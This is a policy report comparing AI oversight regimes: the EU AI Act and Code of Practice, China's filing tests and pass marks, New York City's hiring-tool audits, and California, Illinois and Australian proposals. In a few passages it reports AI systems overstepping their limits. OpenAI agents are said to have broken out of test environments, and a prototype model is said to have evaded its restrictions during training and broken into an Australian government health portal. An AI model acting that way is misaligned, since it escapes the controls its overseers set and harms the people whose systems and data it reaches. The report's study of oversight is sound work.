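The Omnibus shows that the EU is willing to apply a test defined only in words, without waiting for a technical standard. From December 2, 2026, it bans the sale of AI systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, list possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data and filtering outputs. They describe safeguards as adequate if the measures match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce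 the abuse. Nobody has set a maximum success rate for requests for this material. Regulators can still act against obvious failures, but providers with imperfect filters will have to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

This ban addresses a narrower problem than ensuring "appropriate accuracy" in every kind of high-risk system, so it doesn't prove that all the duties could have started on time. The evidence supports a delay for biometric systems more than the general postponement legislators chose.

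### What the Code of Practice asks of frontier developers

The duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

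Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the extra duties on these developers. They must evaluate their models, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer. The Act requires evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it does not contain the protocols or require an external evaluator.

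Independent experts filled in many details of the Act's duties in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Signatories can rely on the Code if the Commission finds it adequate, but it does not create the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

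The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk. It allows two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe" to one that has already gone through the required risk assessment. The new model must not be materially more dangerous than the earlier one.
- The developer searched early, for example through a public call, and could not find a qualified evaluator. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

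The exception for similar models saves scarce evaluators from repeating work, but it relies on the developer's own comparison of the models. The conflicting biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra show the risk. A developer that relied only on its own tests might have skipped the outside evaluation that found large improvements.

The exception for a failed search is harder to judge. Few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks, and a strict rule could keep a safe model off the market because every qualified evaluator was busy. But an evaluator might also decline because the developer offers too little time or insists on controlling publication. The Code reduces this risk by requiring adequate access, time and resources for evaluators. A regulator would still need to see the terms the developer offered to know whether a search was genuine.

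The Code leaves release decisions to developers, not outside evaluators. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may release only models that meet them. For each systemic risk, it normally defines measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests and safeguards. The Code does not set the size of this margin, and METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the developer's choice could depend on the test procedure.

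Two developers can therefore sign the same Code, get the same test result and reach opposite decisions. Letting developers set their own criteria means they can adapt them to their models, and the EU doesn't have to set a number that might soon be out of date. It also lets a company under commercial pressure choose criteria that its next product will meet.

The Code limits this freedom by requiring developers to explain their decisions to the AI Office. Before releasing a model, a signatory has to write a report that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and what would make that justification stop holding. The report resembles a safety case, except that the developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to accept it. The AI Office should at least be able to see and question a developer's criteria for systemic risks, which outsiders couldn't do when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

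### What the Commission can do to a model

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It usually starts with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Panel members must be independent of AI providers, according to rules in EUR-Lex. This requirement is stricter than the evaluator checklist that Bak-Coleman criticised, but it is not yet clear how the Commission will treat recent jobs and pending offers.

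The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission can then request:

- measures to comply with the Act
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

Article 93 requires serious and substantiated concern only for measures to reduce risk. A recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts generally expect official measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would probably need strong evidence for a recall too, but the article sets no metric or pass mark.

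A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Stan also writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, the Act does not require a developer to wait for an evaluation, so a dangerous model can go on sale unless the Commission acts first. For the same reason, a slow office is less likely to delay safe models than it would be under a licensing system.

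If officials in Brussels had learned of the Fable 5 bypass, they could have asked Anthropic for its tests, tried the bypass themselves and opened a structured dialogue before requesting a restriction. They could also have made Anthropic's promises legally binding. These steps are slower than the Commerce Department's letter, but they give a company a better chance to respond. The steps would not have settled how serious a bypass must be to justify a recall. A recall would also do little about a model whose weights are already public.

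### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as August 29. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

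Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. On Mondaq's account, however, most of those companies had to answer questions about copyright rather than dangerous capabilities. Mondaq's account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed, but the Commission has not published the names of the recipients.

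After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, the Commission took a harder public line. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on September 11 that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet fined a model developer under the Act or ordered one to restrict or recall a model. Arab48 notes that a request for information does not mean a company has broken the law.

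Companies that build products on someone else's model can also report suspected violations to the European Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers. These channels could reveal faults that a developer left out of its own report.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argues that the Act can keep pace with AI. She told reporters that the Commission draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts and gives companies guidance on how to evaluate their models and how long this should take, according to Arab48. That guidance could become the start of a common test procedure. The Commission is also building secure test environments to check the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report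 by the German technology site Heise. Until those environments are ready, the Commission will have to rely more on developers' own evidence and on outside experts.

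## China's generative AI filing: numerical pass marks added after the requirement

China also created a legal duty before it had a technical standard, but it enforced the duty at once, whereas the EU postponed part of its own. Since August 15, 2023, companies that offer chatbots, image generators and similar services to the public in mainland China have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the government. A standards committee published tests and pass marks six and a half months after the duty took effect.

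### How officials decided filings before the numbers existed

The requirement comes from Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any chatbot open to the public. An April 2023 draft would have required an assessment of every service offered to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final Measures require output to reflect "core socialist values" but set no metric, threshold or test procedure, and instead refer providers to "relevant state provisions".

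Those provisions did not clearly make release depend on approval. The filing rules dated from 2022 and let companies register a recommendation algorithm up to ten working days after launch. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes how regulators set up a second, much stricter procedure for generative AI, with tests before release. One lawyer explained, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

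Little is known about how officials judged the first services. Bit Wise reports that they initially relied on a 2018 assessment for new technologies, which also involved the police. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a note for clients of the law firm Han Kun, could draw only on existing rules and limited experience. Still, 64 services had completed filing by the end of 2023, based on the totals in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. Officials probably relied mostly on their own judgement, although companies could consult an October draft of the technical document. That draft already listed 31 risks and a limit on unlawful training data, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.

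Companies felt the effects before the Measures came into force. On July 31, 2023, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. Xie and Zhao quote the store's explanation that the apps lacked licences required under earlier rules on synthetic content.

### From the company's own tests to a filing number

An official guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the procedure for a company with its own model:

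1. The company gets a form from the provincial internet regulator.
2. It assesses its model and writes a safety report. The technical standard lets it hire a third party for this.
3. It submits the report, its blocked keywords, its test questions and two kinds of test account, one with content filters and one without.
4. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests.
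5. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review.
6. If the CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number.

Officials can use the account without filters to see how much of a service's safety depends on the filters. SecureBio similarly tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off.

A company that does not satisfy the provincial regulator changes its documents or its model and submits again. If the CAC turns it down, the company has to restart the filing. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said it is not really possible to "fail", because a company can always adjust the model and try again. But the product stays off the market in the meantime. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that officials had tested its model in the company's conference room. The company did not pass the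 first time, did not clearly understand why, and asked its peers for advice. It passed on the second attempt, and the process took months, according to the extracts in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that lawyers have seen many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's view for companies that file their own models. Companies whose apps use a model somebody else has already filed follow a lighter procedure, called registration, and do not have to submit a safety assessment report.

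### The pass marks

The first official numbers came on February 29, 2024, in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business helped draft the document, so companies subject to the rules had a part in setting them. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the technical document's tests with a more detailed version on November 1, 2025, but kept these values:

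| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% contain none of the 31 listed risks |
| Forbidden questions | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Permitted questions | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | The model refuses at most 5% |
| Each source of training data | A random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
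| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

A model that refused every question would pass the test on forbidden questions but fail the one on permitted questions. Including both tests is sensible for any standard based on refusals, because a developer could otherwise make its model look safe by having it refuse permitted questions too.

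The numerical pass marks are not strictly binding. TC260-003 lets a provider report that it does not meet a requirement if it explains why and describes either an equally effective measure or its plan to comply. The document is a reference for regulators and does not require them to approve a model that meets every mark. GB/T 45654-2025 includes the 90% mark and the 5% limit on data sources in its main text, but puts the refusal rates, sample sizes and question banks in an annex "for reference".

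### A worked example of sampling error

A sample of questions can give the wrong result even if the assessor marks every answer correctly. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 89% of all the questions it might face, one point below the pass mark. On 1,000 random questions it will average 890 acceptable answers, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 9.9.

To pass, the model needs at least 900, which is about one standard deviation above its average. The binomial distribution gives a 17% chance of this, so the model passes about one time in six. A model with a true rate of 91% fails about one time in eight. (These figures assume a bank much larger than the sample. If the bank has only 2,000 questions and the model's rate on that bank is exactly 89%, it passes about one time in eleven.)

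A company that could draw new samples until it passed would have a large advantage. With four independent samples, the 89% model has a 52% chance of passing at least once. A regulator can reduce this problem by running its own test or counting every attempt.

Raising the pass mark protects the public but fails more good models. If officials wanted a model with a true rate of 90% to pass no more than one time in 20, they would have to require 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000. A model with a true rate of 91% would then fail almost three times in four. TC260-003 asked for three checks of at least 1,000 questions each, one by people, one with keywords and one with a classifier. If these were independent and equally accurate, and the pass mark stayed at 90%, a model with a true rate of 89% would pass all three only about one time in 200, but a 91% model would fail at least one about one time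 in three.

A larger sample makes both errors less likely. With 10,000 questions, the 89% model would pass less than one time in 1,000, and the 91% model would fail just as rarely. Companies may already have that many questions. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that the CAC required them to prepare 20,000 to 70,000, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. The main cost would be paying people to mark the answers.

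### What the score measures

The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The first group includes subversion of the state, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, pornography and false information. Each of its eight risks needs at least 50 questions, so the group makes up at least 400 of the 2,000 questions in a minimum-sized bank. Politics has a larger share of the refusal test, where roughly half of the questions that companies list for refusal concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party, according to the Journal.

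The permitted questions must also cover China's system, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether. The model can still avoid some political topics. The Financial Times found that most Chinese chatbots rejected questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that some companies blocked every question about President Xi Jinping.

The dangers that most concern American and European regulators count for little in the score. TC260-003 tells providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. But it gives none of these a category of its own among the 31 risks, and it sets no pass mark for them. Officials would have learned little from a good score about the hacking ability at issue in the Fable 5 order.

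The 90% mark also treats all failures alike. A model may give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, whether they infringe copyright or promote terrorism. If one risk accounts for 50 of the 2,000 questions in a bank, a model could fail all 50, answer 93% of the rest acceptably and still average 90.7%. A separate minimum score for each serious risk would prevent this, but each risk would need many more questions to keep sampling error down.

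### Training for the test

A company writes its own question bank, so it can train its model on the test questions. A model that gives acceptable answers to only 80% of new questions, but has learned acceptable answers to half of the bank, would be expected to score 90% on that bank, which is the pass mark.

GB/T 45654-2025 suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again. This is good engineering, but the second score means little unless the company keeps some questions out of training. The standard's annex calls for monthly updates to the banks, which helps only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones. Ben's Bites' *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test* relays a Wall Street Journal report that specialised agencies now help companies pass the test.

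The regulators' own tests are probably harder to train for, because the company doesn't know the questions. When Bit Wise wrote in 2024, the CAC had published nothing about what these tests contain, and some lawyers said it had outsourced them to third parties. The published pass marks are therefore less useful for predicting a decision, since a company can work towards 90% on its own questions and still fail on the regulator's. Regulators could keep the questions secret but publish the scoring rules in the standard, so that companies know how officials will judge them.

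### Filings and changes since 2025

The number of filed services has grown quickly:

| Date | Services filed (total) | Apps registered through a filed model (total) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). New filings rose from 48 in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, to 133 in September and October. The national standard may have made filing easier to prepare for, or companies may just have launched more products.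 The totals show that a mandatory review with pass marks can handle hundreds of services a year, although most of these services are probably far less capable than a frontier model.

The 2025 standard extended the tests to every language and type of content a service offers. It also added rules for models that run on a user's device, whose providers must be able to send out security updates. The CAC has since begun to list these services separately. According to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), seven phone-based services completed filing in July and August 2026. Three more did so in the next two months. The later group also included a service that imitates human interaction, and China introduced separate rules for such services in July.

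TC260-003 required any service built on another company's model to use a filed model, which in effect excluded foreign models that nobody had filed in China. The 2025 standard's requirements for models omit this restriction, but registration is still open only to apps that use a filed model.

### Whether officials treat companies alike

The government publishes successful filings but not failures or waiting times, so outsiders cannot compare how often different companies have to try again. In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36Kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed filing. Bit Wise warns that the rest were not necessarily rejected, since research institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have wanted to release them.

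The evidence of unequal treatment comes mainly from interviews. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the procedure kept changing, so experiences might differ between two companies, or for the same company three months later. Some lawyers said provincial regulators ran their own tests, while others said they only forwarded documents, so practice may have differed by province. Beijing had over 200 filed models in January 2026, 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Many of China's AI companies are based there, so this isn't good evidence of favouritism. Officials also tested models from the large companies ByteDance and Alibaba as well as from start-ups, according to Davies (2024), in *Communist AI?*.

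The rules are much less demanding for services aimed at corporate customers than for public chatbots, and Bit Wise suggests that some companies may therefore focus on business customers or launch abroad while they wait. The CAC was struggling with the number of applications in 2024 and considered reserving the full review for riskier models.

Many products seem to have reached the public without following the rules. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, regulators took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly review by the law firm Merits & Tree. That is more than ten times the number of services on the filing list, but the total covers several kinds of violation and does not show how many products should have filed.

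## Laws that require an independent audit but set no pass mark

Since July 5, 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using automated tools to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The city took the opposite approach to China: it defined exactly what auditors must calculate but set no limit on the result, so the law lets employers who meet these requirements use a tool however biased the results are.

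Researchers and state officials have had time to study how this worked. Illinois and California have since passed laws on outside scrutiny of frontier models, and Australia plans one, but it is too early for comparable results.

### How a bias audit works

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and then works out an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

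Suppose a hiring tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by men's, or 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 does not adopt this threshold. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, employers do not have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. An employer can publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

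An automatic pass mark of 0.8 would fail some fair tools by chance when few people apply. If a tool selects 40% of both men and women in the long run, and 100 of each apply, the ratio will fall below 0.8 about one time in five. With 1,000 of each, this would almost never happen. The city could instead have required employers to respond to a low ratio by explaining it or testing the tool on more applicants, which would not have blocked fair tools because of a small sample.

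Auditors did not apply even this simple formula consistently. No ratio should exceed 1, because each group's selection rate is divided by the highest group's rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to November 2024. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

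### What a published ratio can hide

Some tools give applicants a score instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only applicants with much higher scores. An invented example shows the difference:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Scores above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
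| Top 20 scores, invited to interview | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The employer would publish a perfect ratio of 1.0, although a woman had only a quarter of a man's chance of an interview.

The choice of data also affects the result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules do not settle whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. One auditor told them that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though auditors said they would never do this. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and, because the national population is about half female, assumed an even split, which the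 city's rules forbid.

An audit may use artificial test data if the employer has too few real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that some of these audits had little connection to the tool's real effects. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.

Missing information about applicants was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selects *s* of the *n* known applicants in a group, and *x* applicants have not given the relevant information, the group's true selection rate lies between

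*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would fall to 45/140, or 0.32, and the ratio to 0.64. If all 40 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to 1.21.

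On this calculation, 70% of the ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Even at 28%, a published ratio just above 0.8 is weak evidence of fairness.

### How few audits employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job applicants could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They counted 18 employers with audits and 13 with notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

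The students searched only a few months after enforcement began and could not see notices that employers sent to people who had already applied. Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market. However, Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching over a longer period and found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. They found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report for 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year.

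The city could have made the audits much easier to find by collecting them on one website. Instead, each employer posts its own, and some replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. This made it hard for researchers, let alone job applicants, to see whether a tool had improved.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

Many employers may not have had to publish anything, so the low numbers do not show how many broke the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

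Suppose two employers use the same scoring tool. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and experience 30%. It needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. The second gives the score and the interview 40% each and experience 20%. It does not need an audit because the score does not outweigh the interview. Applicants cannot see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered".

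The narrow definition resulted partly from lobbying. Groves and colleagues found that companies selling hiring tools had asked the city for narrower definitions and exceptions. Civil society groups warned that the words "substantially assist" would let employers declare themselves exempt, but the city kept the wording.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. The employer might not use a hiring tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might have hidden an unfavourable audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so the law may have changed some behaviour without producing an audit.

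Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit private. The law's fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants or federal officials bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them, according to Wright and colleagues.

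The published ratios give mixed evidence of how much employers hid. In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Both results can be true because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. The later figure shows that many employers published unfavourable results, but nobody knows how many others kept them private.

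### The city missed violations in the audits it checked

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's office reported at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

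These were only potential violations, and some companies may have had more than one. But the comparison probably understates the city's difficulties, because the review left out employers that had published nothing. City officials had taken the 32 companies from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union compiled from published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

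The city relied mainly on complaints to find other violations. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, applicants would rarely know that an employer had used a tool that needed an audit, so the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers obeyed the law.

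City officials replied that they saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. They accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper describes the Comptroller's main findings the same way.

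Enforcement may now improve. The agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget, and it has made automated decisions a priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). More inspections could lead more employers to publish audits, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 could still comply without changing its tool.

### California defines the evaluators before the audit

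Auditing frontier models is technically harder than comparing selection rates, and there is little agreement even about the main risks, as the Center for Democracy and Technology points out in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). But only a few companies build frontier models, so a regulator can identify them far more easily than it can find every New York employer that uses a hiring tool. Null compliance should therefore be less of a problem.

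California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, lets developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach helps when officials do not know enough to write detailed rules. Acting too early could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. Disclosure should give officials the evidence they need to write better rules later.

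New York's experience suggests that requiring audits without a pass mark works only if officials carefully specify the evidence they require. After 16 months and 116 audits, missing data and inconsistent methods still made it hard to compare hiring tools. California must similarly decide how detailed developers' safety frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Its law, SB 53, sets no pass mark, so evidence of a serious risk would not automatically keep a model off the market.

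California's two laws on evaluators, SB 813 (standards) and AB 1405 (the registry), address a weakness in New York City's approach. The city does not approve auditors, and the people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about who counted as one. Some employers had given the audit to another department of the same company. A registry can help exclude unsuitable evaluators, but it does not specify what the others should test.

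Governor Newsom's expert group was due to advise in November 2026 on whether to define an adequate audit. It also has to consider whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept evaluators inside their companies. Neither question covers what a developer must do if an audit finds serious problems. If the state defines an adequate audit but not the required response, a developer could pay for a thorough evaluation, receive a damning report and release the model anyway.

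State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, wants governments and AI companies to form committees to set standards, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Companies would bring expertise that officials lack, but they would also help write the tests for their own products, as Baidu and Alibaba did in China. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators share their results so others can judge their work. The New York case supports her suggestion, since outside researchers found impossible ratios and random test data there only because employers had to publish their audits.

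### Illinois and the limits of a yearly audit

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. Singer and colleagues say SB 53 inspired the state's approach, but a regular audit goes further than disclosure by the developer alone.

A yearly schedule suits an audit of a company's procedures better than a test of each model. A company that kept up the pace of OpenAI's last two Astra releases would release almost five models between annual audits. An auditor could check once a year whether the company had followed its own safety rules for all of them. But if the audit is meant to find dangerous abilities in a particular model, the results will often arrive after customers have started using it.

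Illinois therefore needs to define an adequate audit in a way that makes clear which of these jobs the auditor has. The consequences should also depend on what the auditor finds. A company can correct poor record-keeping while its models stay on sale, but a finding that a model helps people make a biological weapon calls for immediate restrictions. Without a duty to act, the audit might only add to the public record, as in New York. The 2028 start gives Illinois time to learn from California's experts, unless Congress overrides state laws first.

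### Australia would regulate the company as well as the model

On November 10, 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security requirements for all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in the country. Under the proposed Australian AI Standards, companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
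- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The government has not published a draft law or a starting date, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). It also has not defined a frontier AI company or a serious risk, or said what an independent evaluation would involve.

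The regulator and the institute seem likely to shape the definition of an adequate audit, but the government has not said who will decide it, or whether an unfavorable evaluation could keep a model off the market. A finding of serious danger might show that the company had failed in its duty to manage risks, which could lead to a penalty. But without a threshold, the company could argue that it had managed the risk well enough.

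A parliamentary committee's final report has since proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, with "employee-like access" to the companies' systems and activities. Companies that train models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Companies would then not have to host a separate team for every country where they do business, but Australia would depend on foreign institutes to examine the models thoroughly and share their findings. The government has not yet turned the recommendations into law.

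### Harm that happens before release

A condition on release would have missed another case of harm besides the Hugging Face break-in. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training and broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics, including Medicare data. The model reached a section with private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), although Bloomberg reported that the information was not sensitive personal data. OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that staff checked once a day.

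An evaluation just before launch would have come too late. If OpenAI had decided never to sell the prototype, the evaluation might not have happened. China's filing rules have the same gap, because they apply only to services that companies offer to the public.

Australia's approach is to require security controls at all stages of development. The government could make these controls a condition of doing business in Australia, even for a company that trains its models in the United States. This would let it influence development long before a product reaches the market.

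Controls during training, such as cutting the prototype off from the internet, might have stopped the June break-in, but OpenAI already had restrictions and the model got around them. A law that only requires a company to "maintain security controls" would not establish whether those restrictions were adequate, so Australia would still need a standard for the training environment. That may be easier to write than a standard for a model's behaviour, because an inspector can check network connections, access rights and monitoring without predicting everything the model might do.

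Evaluators would also need access during training. An annual visit, or a test of the finished model, could easily miss a prototype that existed for a few weeks. The committee's proposal for evaluators inside companies is therefore more useful than a requirement to submit models before release, because those evaluators could examine unreleased systems and check whether staff were following the company's security rules.

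The duty to report incidents would have had a clearer effect in this case. With a deadline of a few days, the government could have avoided most of the three-month wait, and officials could have secured the portal and warned other agencies sooner. The deadline would not have prevented the intrusion.

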